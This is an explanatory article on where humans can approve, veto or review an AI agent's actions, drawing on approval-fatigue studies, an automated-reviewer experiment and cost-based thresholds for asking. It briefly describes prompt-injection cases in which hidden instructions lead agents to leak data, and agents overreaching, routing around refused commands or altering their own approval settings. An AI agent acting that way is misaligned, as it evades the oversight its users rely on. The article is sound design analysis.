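# Human control over AI agent actions: before each action, above a threshold, at irreversible decisions, outside authority limits, and after execution

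## At what points can a human control what an AI agent does?

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that pursues a task by taking actions through tools. A tool is software that lets the model affect something beyond its own text, such as a web browser, a command line, an email account or a bank's payment service. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents similarly. However, there is no consensus on a definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

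Human control matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent's mistake, such as a wrong payment, can take effect before anyone sees it, while a chatbot's wrong answer does no damage until a reader relies on it. But IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, so whoever deploys an agent has to choose when a person steps in.

An action is one tool call with an effect, such as running a command, sending a message or making a payment. A control point is a place in an agent's operation where a human can decide, stop or correct an action. Delegation means letting the agent settle a decision without a human's prior consent. There are five control points to consider:

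- The human approves every action before it happens.
- The human approves only actions above a threshold, which is a value of money, estimated risk or uncertainty.
- The human approves irreversible actions, meaning those that nobody can undo at acceptable cost.
- The human decides whatever lies beyond the agent's authority limit, the boundary of what the agent may do, use or spend.
- The human reviews actions once they have taken effect.

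### Where the points fall in the agent's cycle

An agent works in a cycle. The model makes or revises a plan, then proposes an action by writing the name of a tool and the details the tool needs, which for a payment are the payee, the account and the amount. The proposal is only text until a surrounding program, called the harness, reads it and executes the call. The result, perhaps a confirmation or an error message, goes back to the model, which uses it to plan the next step.

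Four of the five control points fall between the agent's proposal of an action and its execution. The harness holds the call, shows it to a person and runs it only if that person approves. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) divides such a review into steps: the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. The four points differ in what makes the harness stop. It can stop for every action, or only for actions that exceed a numerical threshold, appear on a list of irreversible actions, or fall outside the agent's permissions. The fifth control point is review after execution.

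Current products use several such tests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists the coding tool Cursor among systems that request approval when estimated risk passes a threshold, and Microsoft's Agent Framework as one that supports escalation when the agent's confidence drops too low. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build these systems, treats autonomy as a harness setting that an organisation can adjust for each task and tool.

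A person can also step in earlier, by reviewing the agent's plan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review, editing a proposed action, and redirecting an agent mid-task as forms of oversight that go beyond approving or rejecting single actions. Plan review is useful, but it doesn't replace control at any of the five points. For example, someone who approves the plan "pay this week's invoices" has not yet seen the account numbers.

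### One Monday in a small firm

Suppose the owner of a small firm has an agent that reads invoices, answers suppliers, pays bills and deletes old records. One Monday it reads twenty invoices, which is not an action in the sense above because it changes nothing. It then proposes twelve actions: six emails, five payments (€40, €95, €180, €620 and €4,800) and the deletion of a folder of old invoices.

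Three of the twelve are mistakes. The €4,800 is going to a new bank account, whose details came in an email from a fraudster posing as a regular supplier. One of the six emails accepts a twelve-month contract that the owner doesn't want. The folder holds six-year-old invoices that the firm must keep for another year.

If the owner approves every action, she gets twelve requests, and all three mistakes are among them. She may still miss them because of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many similar requests.

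With a threshold of €500, she gets two approval requests, for the €620 and the €4,800, so she has a chance to catch the fraud. The contract email and the deletion have no price, so the agent does both without asking her.

If only irreversible actions need approval, the number the owner must review depends on what counts as irreversible. IMDA's examples are permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments. By that reading, all twelve actions wait for her approval, just as they would if she reviewed every action. She might instead reason that a supplier will credit a mistaken €40 and that a second email can correct a clumsy first one, and review only deletions and payments to accounts the firm has never paid before. She then gets two requests, one to delete the folder and one to pay the €4,800. The contract email goes out without her approval, though the year's commitment it makes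 may also be hard to escape.

Under an authority limit, the owner decides in advance what the agent may do: answer questions about orders, pay invoices from suppliers on her list, and delete records more than five years old. The agent isn't authorized to accept contracts, so it refers that decision to her. The €4,800 payment goes through because the invoice bears a listed supplier's name. The deletion also goes through, because she set the minimum age too low.

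With review after execution, she sees nothing on Monday. On Friday she opens a log of all twelve actions and, if she reads closely, finds the three mistakes. She can call the bank, write to the supplier and look for a backup of the folder, but the outcome now depends on how they respond and whether a backup exists.

The form of an approval request also matters. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, instead of long logs or raw data. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, explains complicated commands and any side effects in plain language. For the owner, "€4,800 to a regular supplier, account changed last week" is a far better prompt than an account number alone. A request can also offer more choices than yes or no. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers simple confirmation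 for straightforward cases and a "return of control" when a person needs to change the details or add context.

### Prior approval, veto and review

Prior approval, a veto and review after execution differ in what happens when the human does nothing. Suppose the owner is asleep when the agent proposes the €4,800 payment. If the payment needs prior approval, it waits until a human says yes, so the money stays where it is. If she has a veto, her phone shows that the payment will leave in an hour, and it leaves then because nobody has stopped it. If she only reviews payments after execution, the money has gone before she could know about it.

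A veto is a different way of running the first four control points rather than a sixth one, since any test that can make an action wait for approval can also make it wait for a countdown to end. The boundary between those four points and review after execution is less clear. *Externalization in LLM Agents* uses "post-execution review" partly for arrangements in which the agent does the work and a person inspects the result before it becomes final. If the agent saves an email to the supplier as a draft and the owner presses send, the owner is giving prior approval of the sending, because nothing has reached the supplier yet.

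People often describe these differences in terms of a loop, and the best-known definitions come from the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) divides robotic weapons into those that select targets and use force only on a human command (human in the loop), those that do so under an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that do so without human input (out of the loop). An owner who approves a payment in advance is in the loop, and one who can veto it is on the loop. An owner who reviews a payment only after execution is out of the loop for that payment, although she can still change the rules for the next one.

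The terms have become less precise as they spread to civilian software. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes an on-the-loop application as one that can more or less run by itself under normal conditions. In *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, the person on the loop supervises aggregate behaviour. Such a supervisor might notice that payments have doubled this month but be unable to stop any individual payment, so the phrase "human on the loop" doesn't establish that anyone can veto an action.

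A formal veto doesn't guarantee much control either. Human Rights Watch classes a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. A ten-minute window to veto an agent's action would fail that test if it opened at three in the morning, when the supervisor is likely to be asleep. People also move between approving each action and monitoring the agent with the power to interrupt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic, which suggest that experienced users let more actions through automatically but interrupt the agent more often.

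### The older scale of automation

Engineers classified machines by these distinctions long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators, and proposed ten levels from full human control to full automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) introduced the widely cited version of this scale. The wording below follows the plain restatement in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard.

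| Level | What the system does | Does it ask, allow a veto or inform? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no assistance | The human decides and acts |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | The human decides and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The human decides and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The human decides and acts |
| 5 | Executes once the human approves | Asks |
| 6 | Executes after a limited time for objections | Allows a veto |
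| 7 | Executes, then tells the human | Informs |
| 8 | Executes, and tells the human on request | Informs only on request |
| 9 | Executes, and tells the human if the system judges it necessary | Informs at its own discretion |
| 10 | Acts with no human involvement | None of these |

Of the ten levels, only level 5 has the agent ask for approval before acting, and only one lets a human veto the action. At level 4, the agent would prepare a payment and the owner would enter it at the bank herself, whereas at level 5 the agent would make the payment once she approved it. The FAA standard advises against going beyond level 4 for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, which is stricter than requiring prior approval.

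The scale has no level for a threshold, a list of irreversible actions or an authority limit. It describes how a system handles one kind of task, whereas under those three rules a system handles some actions differently from others. With a €500 threshold, the owner's agent works at level 5 for the €620 payment and at level 7 or 8 for the €40 one. Parasuraman and colleagues made the scale more flexible in another way, by distinguishing four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. An agent may read every invoice unsupervised but need approval to pay any of them. Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that the single dimension is "mind-limiting" because a well-designed system can combine high automation with high human control.

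### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. The small firm's owner could hold any of these roles.

A user acting as *operator* does the purchasing herself and asks the agent for help with tasks such as summarising an invoice. As *collaborator*, she shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can edit its plan or take over a task halfway. As *consultant*, she leaves the planning and the work to the agent, which asks for her preferences and direction; she can pause it and request changes but cannot take over the work. As *approver*, she has to respond only when the agent cannot resolve something alone, such as a failure, a missing password or a consequential action that needs her approval. As *observer*, she can only read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch.

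In the small firm, thresholds, irreversible decisions and authority limits mostly fall under the approver's role, and review after execution falls under the observer's. Approving every action resembles the operator's role, in which the agent executes nothing it has suggested until the user agrees. But an operator also does the planning, and the owner who clicks through twelve requests does none. IMDA, which cites the essay, reduces the roles to four and ties them more closely to control points. The human approves every action at the lowest level, and at the third approves only critical ones, such as deleting a database or paying more than a predefined amount.

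In Feng and colleagues' five-level scheme, the user can be another AI agent, so an "approver" need not be a person. Their observer can correct the agent only by shutting it down. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the same five levels for public administration, but describes an observer who monitors and can intervene.

### Autonomy and agency

These levels all measure autonomy, which Feng and colleagues define as how far developers have designed an agent to run without its user's involvement. They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends on the agent's tools. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy but low agency if it processes large volumes of sums in the background without supervision. An agent with many tools that regularly stops for its user's feedback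 has more agency and less autonomy. IMDA makes nearly the same distinction between an agent's "action-space" and its autonomy.

Safin and Balta also divide agency into five levels: reasoning over the provided text alone, using safe internal tools, reading outside sources, making changes that are easy to reverse, and making changes that are hard to reverse, such as payments and final submissions. They insist that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorises it. The owner's approval may make deleting the folder legitimate, but it doesn't make the deletion easier to undo.

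Whoever deploys an agent can therefore limit harm by adding control points, which lower its autonomy, or by removing or weakening its tools, which lowers its agency. Changing the tools is sometimes easier. If the owner replaces the delete function with one that moves files to an archive, Monday's mistake with the folder is easy to undo, and she doesn't need to approve the action. Safin and Balta argue that autonomy and agency are linked, because the more an agent does alone, the fewer chances a human has to correct it, and so the less its tools should be able to do.

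### Using several points at once

A single system can use more than one control point. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, which stop the work at a fixed step however confident the agent is, from escalation, in which the agent stops because it judges that it cannot or should not continue. Checkpoints suit risks the designer can foresee, while escalation suits cases nobody could specify in advance.

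Tencent's CodeBuddy applies different approval rules to different actions. By default, it reads files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission for a shell command can be permanent for that command or project. If a later command looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can require approval again, even if the user has already allowed a similar one.

The firm's owner could do something similar. She could let the agent pay listed suppliers up to €500 and require it to refer anything outside its authority to her. She would decide on larger payments, new bank accounts and deletions herself, and read the log on Fridays. On that Monday, she would receive four requests instead of twelve: the two larger payments, the folder and the contract. These include all three mistakes, though her rules happen to fit that day's mistakes. If the agent had paid the same €180 invoice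 twice, she would have found out on Friday, when she read the log.

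## What does approving every action achieve?

Approving every action gives a human more chances to stop an agent than any other control point. The harness holds each proposed action until a person allows or denies it. If they deny it, the model has to try something else or give up.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found some form of this check in 15 of the 21 agent systems it examined in April 2026. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes one on a platform for running scientific workflows. The platform's default setting is strict but still delegates some decisions to the agents, which can read logs and edit the user's project files without asking. They must wait for a yes or no before submitting a workflow or writing a file anywhere else. Requiring approval to write other files protects the check itself, because an agent that could edit its own configuration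 without asking could also change which actions need approval.

Approving every action is meant to ensure that nothing takes effect without a human's consent. This requires an approver who has time for each request and keeps paying attention, and prompts that make clear what each action will do. Time runs short first, because a single instruction to a coding agent, such as "refactor the authentication module", can trigger dozens of prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about such requests and surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that approvals defeat the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

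### A test with 1,053 reviewers

The most direct evidence on attention comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer. In August 2026 the company announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, would by default use an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a human. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly with an experiment.

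Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

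The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a human approved, while humans blocked six that it allowed. The rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
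| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated reviewer stopped alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the automated reviewer missed, well below their overall rate.

The catch rate, *r*, is the share of harmful actions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops. In this experiment, humans caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. If the small firm's owner has the early rate on Monday, and her chances of catching each of the three mistakes are independent, the probability that she misses all three is (1 − 0.17)³, or about 57%. If the same three requests came after fifty others, that probability would be about 86%.

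The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the command appeared, so part of the fall may reflect differences between the testers who saw it early and those who saw it late.

Other features of the design could bias the result in either direction. The testers had none of their own code or data at risk, which probably made them less careful than a developer guarding her own database. But they were at work, they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous. A subtler command might have fooled more of them. Each tester had only one trial, so the experiment can't show whether people become more careful after a mistake. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the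 automated reviewer blocked harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer who blocks every command will catch all the dangerous ones.

I don't expect the exact figure of 13.6% to hold elsewhere, but these weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for sessions with the automated reviewer was 2.4%. A model graded the harm. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

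In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. But Willison points out that the automated reviewer still missed 11% of the commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In Willison's example, a software package's documentation tells the agent to download "model files" before running the tests, using a tool that steals data. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

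Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice is compatible with its experiment if such changes are rare, since someone who reviews one a week is likely to read it more carefully than a tester reads the fiftieth prompt of the day.

### How people handle prompts at work

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. A perfectly attentive reviewer would do the same if 97 of every 100 requests were harmless, so this figure doesn't prove that users are careless. The catch rate, which is the share of harmful requests that reviewers refuse, is more informative.

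The number of users who have stopped the prompts from appearing is better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node script, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts altogether.

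Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. Most (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is sensible, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the commands that should have prompted a closer look, so I would treat these self-reports with caution.

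Developers who carefully review the code their agents write don't necessarily review the agents' actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code is no substitute for reviewing the actions, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

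Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more careful either. Of this group, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't establish the cause, and its sample, recruited through social media, referrals and a paid panel, doesn't represent all developers. Still, it gives little reason to expect that warning people about incidents will make them read prompts.

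Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, less often skipped close review when approving four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

### Approving plans instead of steps

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for individual actions.

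That 39% isn't comparable with the testers' 13.6%, because nobody planted dangerous plans among the real ones and many of the rejections probably express a preference for another approach. But the figure does suggest that people engage with plans. A plan is written in ordinary language and concerns what the user wanted, which she knows better than anyone. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason. A good plan can expose a misunderstanding or a poor approach before work starts.

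A user who approves only the plan doesn't see details that the agent fills in later. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a user study of an everyday assistant, the agent first writes a plan in steps. It then turns each step into one call to a tool, such as creating an alarm, and the user can approve the call, give feedback or specify a different action. In the small firm, a plan that read "accept the twelve-month contract and delete the six-year-old invoices" would give the owner a fair chance of catching two of Monday's three mistakes, but she would still miss the payment to the fraudster's account.

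An agent that is refused permission to run one command can look for another way to do the same thing. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people specify whether they are refusing a single action or the whole approach.

### What a prompt leaves out

Even an attentive approver can decide only on what she sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both).

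The prompts were uninformative mainly because they showed a command rather than its effect on the user's files. In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a dense line of shell code that checked for the file, edited it and searched it afterwards. It also included an option to turn off approval requests for "sed -i", a command that edits files in place, so a hurried click could have waived approval for later edits too.

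Short commands can be just as opaque. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. An ordinary build command can run hidden code from a malicious component, and that code might read the user's login keys. Zhong and colleagues collected cases in which something was wrong, so their counts can't be used to estimate how often prompts mislead people in general.

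Sometimes the approval prompt is clear but the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so the user would have to remember or reconstruct how the agent made the file to see why she should refuse.

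### Do better prompts help?

Hossain and colleagues tested four interfaces for presenting such requests, each with 20 volunteers. Each of the 80 volunteers judged six harmless and six unsafe requests, for 960 decisions in total.

| Interface | What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
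| Exact details | Also the precise inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | Also the user's original instructions and every earlier event | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence view | The same facts as the log, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence view adds no facts to the log, but states the important connection in a sentence, for example that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. That may help further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence view than with the log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, the two interfaces did equally badly, with seven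 unsafe approvals out of 30 each.

Better prompts also take more time and effort. At these median speeds, the owner's twelve requests would take a little over three minutes with the conventional prompt and nearly seven with the consequence view. A developer facing a hundred requests would spend 27 minutes with the first and 55 with the second. Participants rated both fuller interfaces much more demanding than the conventional prompt, and they refused slightly more harmless requests with them.

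Even with the conventional prompt, these volunteers stopped 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers stopped. The tasks differed too much for a strict comparison, but I suspect much of the gap comes from how often unsafe requests appeared. Participants in this study had no other work and reviewed only twelve requests, half of them unsafe. Anthropic's testers had coding to do and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. A clearer prompt helps people who read it, but their study can't show whether people would still read it by the fiftieth request.

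The consequence view also depends on the software that writes its statements. The statements in the user study were correct, but when Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring software separately, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer would get no accurate statement about the ones it missed. A confidently worded but wrong summary could make people less careful than no summary, so the design links each statement to the events behind it.

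### Earlier evidence from plants and cockpits

Psychologists had found these problems in industrial plants and aircraft decades earlier. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An approval prompt, unlike a quiet display, demands a response, but Bainbridge doubted that requiring a response keeps people attentive. Plants often made operators keep a written log of readings, and she observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

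Bainbridge also pointed out that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. Similarly, a developer who uses an agent for work she couldn't easily do herself may be unable to judge the commands it proposes. For rare, urgent events, Bainbridge suggested an automatic alarm, but she then asked who would notice when the alarm failed. The same question applies to an automated reviewer that misses 11% of dangerous commands.

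Aviation researchers call prior approval *management by consent*, meaning the automation can't act until the pilot explicitly agrees. Under *management by exception*, it can act unless the pilot intervenes, much like a veto. Pilots tend to prefer consent because it leaves them in control, but lean towards exception when they are busy or the task matters less.

Having to approve the automation's actions gave pilots less control than they might have thought. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. In each descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice these conflicts and let the proposed action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to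 miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

The explanation, according to Olson (2001) in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, is that pilots look for signs that the system is doing what they asked, so they rarely find something they didn't ask for. For example, when a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions for the approach. Pilots who check that the new runway is there often don't notice that the restrictions are gone. In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the relevant information still missed the error because the page was cluttered with similar numbers.

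An agent that deletes an extra folder while tidying up poses the same problem for its approver. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three permission designs and found that people had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. A second approver may not help much. Olson reports that the second pilot in a crew catches relatively few errors, because both pilots have a similar awareness of the situation and the automation.

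Olson and Sarter tested only management by consent, so their experiment doesn't show that management by exception would have worked better. Requiring consent still protects the small firm's owner when she is asleep or away from her desk. But if she is approving her fiftieth request of the day out of habit, the €4,800 payment will probably go out whether the agent needs her prior approval or she only has a veto.

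## How should a threshold decide what a human sees?

People catch fewer harmful actions as requests pile up, so a reviewer should focus on the actions where her attention does the most good. A threshold is a simple way to choose them. The right value depends on how much harm she would prevent, how much time she would spend, and how much harm she would do by mistakenly refusing actions.

### When is it worth asking?

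Suppose the harness can either run a proposed action or ask a human first. Six quantities matter:

- *p* is the probability that the action is harmful.
- *L* is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead.
- *r* is the reviewer's catch rate.
- *c* is the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and the delay.
- *f* is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses.
- *B* is the benefit of a harmless action, which a refusal forfeits.

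If the harness runs the action without asking, the expected loss is *p·L*. If it asks, the reviewer misses a share 1 − *r* of harmful actions, so the expected loss falls to (1 − *r*)*·p·L*. Asking therefore prevents *r·p·L* of harm on average. It costs *c* every time, and there is also a probability of *f·*(1 − *p*) that the reviewer refuses a harmless action and forfeits *B*. Asking is worthwhile when

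*r·p·L* > *c* + *f·*(1 − *p*)*·B*

If we ignore mistaken refusals, *f* is zero and the harness should ask whenever *p* is above *c*/(*r·L*). For example, suppose asking costs $1, which is about a minute of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour, and the reviewer catches 60% of harmful actions. A possible loss of $500 then justifies asking if the chance of harm is above 0.33%, or one in 300. For a possible loss of $10,000, the threshold is 0.017%, or one in 6,000.

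A catch rate of 60% is optimistic. At the 17% and 5% that Anthropic's testers managed early and late in a session, the thresholds are higher:

| Catch rate | Ask about a $500 loss if *p* is above | Ask about a $10,000 loss if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.33% | 0.017% |
| 17% | 1.2% | 0.059% |
| 5% | 4% | 0.2% |

A tired reviewer should get fewer requests, because each review does less good. The actions that no longer get reviewed still carry risk. A 3% chance of losing $500 is an expected loss of $15, and if a reviewer can't reduce it, the deployer needs some other protection.

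Mistaken refusals raise the threshold further. Solving the inequality for *p* gives

*p* > (*c* + *f·B*)/(*r·L* + *f·B*)

If the reviewer refuses one in ten harmless actions, and each harmless action is worth $20, the threshold for a $500 loss triples from 0.33% to 0.99%.

The harness can also block an action without asking anyone. Mathematically, this is like asking a reviewer who costs nothing and refuses everything, so *c* is 0, *r* and *f* are both 1, and the threshold becomes *B*/(*L* + *B*). *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard formula to models that review code. If accepting a bad change does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the reviewer should reject any change with more than a 1 in 11 chance of failing.

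Blocking is sometimes better than asking, because a human reviewer lets some harm through. With the same $10,000 loss, a benefit of $20, a 60% catch rate and no mistaken refusals, asking is the best choice only when *p* is between 0.017% and about 0.47%. Above that, blocking is better because the expected harm the reviewer would miss is greater than the benefit of letting her approve safe actions. For example, Anthropic designed Claude Code's automated reviewer never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave the automatic mode or run the command herself.

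### Chow's reject option

Researchers in pattern recognition worked on a similar problem long before AI agents existed. A machine that sorts letters by postcode can guess an illegible postcode or abstain and pass the letter to a clerk. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for choosing between them. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that under this rule, the machine should abstain when the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from abstaining.

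*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two labels, positive and negative. If abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, the machine should answer "positive" when the probability of "positive" is above 80%, answer "negative" when it is below 20%, and abstain in between. An agent's harness has the same three options if it can run an action, block it or ask a human.

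With a perfect reviewer (*r* = 1 and *f* = 0), the asking rule reduces to *p·L* > *c*, which is Chow's rule for an action that would otherwise run. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of abstaining vary from case to case, which suits agents because a shell script takes longer to check than a payment. Later work on *learning to defer* also allows for errors by the human who receives the case, much as *r* and *f* do here.

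Chow's rule assumes the machine's probability estimates are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. For an agent, that might mean one threshold for payments and another for deletions.

### Money, estimated risk and stated confidence

A money threshold is the easiest to enforce. The harness can read the amount from the payment call, so the decision doesn't depend on a model's judgement. But the amount measures only *L*, and a single limit for all payments is right only if they are about equally likely to be harmful. If asking costs the small firm's owner €1 and she catches 60% of bad payments, her €500 limit makes sense when about one payment in 300 is bad. If 5% of payments to new bank accounts are fraudulent, she should review any such payment above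 €33. If only 0.01% of payments to a supplier she has paid for years are bad, she could raise the limit for that supplier to almost €17,000. A money threshold also fails when the price understates the loss, or when there is no price, as with the contract email.

A threshold on estimated risk can cover every kind of action, but the estimates must be calibrated, meaning that about 1% of actions given a 1% chance of harm turn out to be harmful. The estimates should also depend only on the evidence. If the owner decides that fraud would cost her twice as much as she had thought, she should review more payments, but the estimated chance that each one is fraudulent should stay the same.

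Kudum and colleagues tested whether language models keep their estimate of the chance of failure separate from how bad a mistake would be. Four models reviewed 720 proposed code changes, half of which had failed automated tests. One version of the prompt treated accepting a bad change as being as bad as rejecting a good one, and the other treated it as ten times as bad. The code and other evidence were identical, yet the models' estimates differed between versions by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average.

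Much of that difference seems to be noise, because the estimates also varied between runs of the same prompt. Changing the costs added between 2 and 7 points to this variation, and for one of the four models the increase could have been chance. The noise is itself a problem, because an estimate that can move by several points between identical runs is far too unstable for a threshold of 0.33%. One model also gave the threshold in its prompt as its own estimate in 37 of 80 cases, but never gave that number in matched cases where the prompt didn't contain it.

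Kudum and colleagues suggest asking the model to estimate the risk without mentioning costs, then applying the costs in ordinary code. When the models made the decision themselves under ten-to-one costs, all four did worse than a policy of rejecting every change. Applying the same rule in code to estimates made under equal costs reduced every model's losses, but still didn't beat rejecting everything. This may be less discouraging for agents, since half the changes in the test were bad, while most of an agent's actions are harmless.

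Calibration is hard to check when harms are rare. If the risk is one in 6,000, a firm would need to label tens of thousands of similar actions to learn whether an estimate was roughly right. In practice, a firm can use a risk threshold to sort actions into broad groups, but not to measure small probabilities precisely.

The agent's stated confidence is the weakest of the three signals. Language models frequently misstate their confidence, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government. Even a well-calibrated agent may be confident about the wrong question. For example, it could be 99% sure that it can complete a payment but not know whether the owner would want it to. A confidence threshold works only if the agent estimates the chance that the user would object, and if its confidence falls when it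 has overlooked something. Many mistakes don't lower the agent's confidence. One cause of dangerous actions listed in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is an agent's mistaken belief that a shared resource is only a test copy, which would leave its confidence high.

If the agent applies the threshold itself, its attitude to risk may also affect when it asks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) inferred models' attitudes to risk from the contracts they accepted and their own estimates of success. All the models were risk-averse, though the degree varied with their wealth. Two agents with the same estimate of success might therefore make different decisions about when to ask, unless the harness applies the threshold for them.

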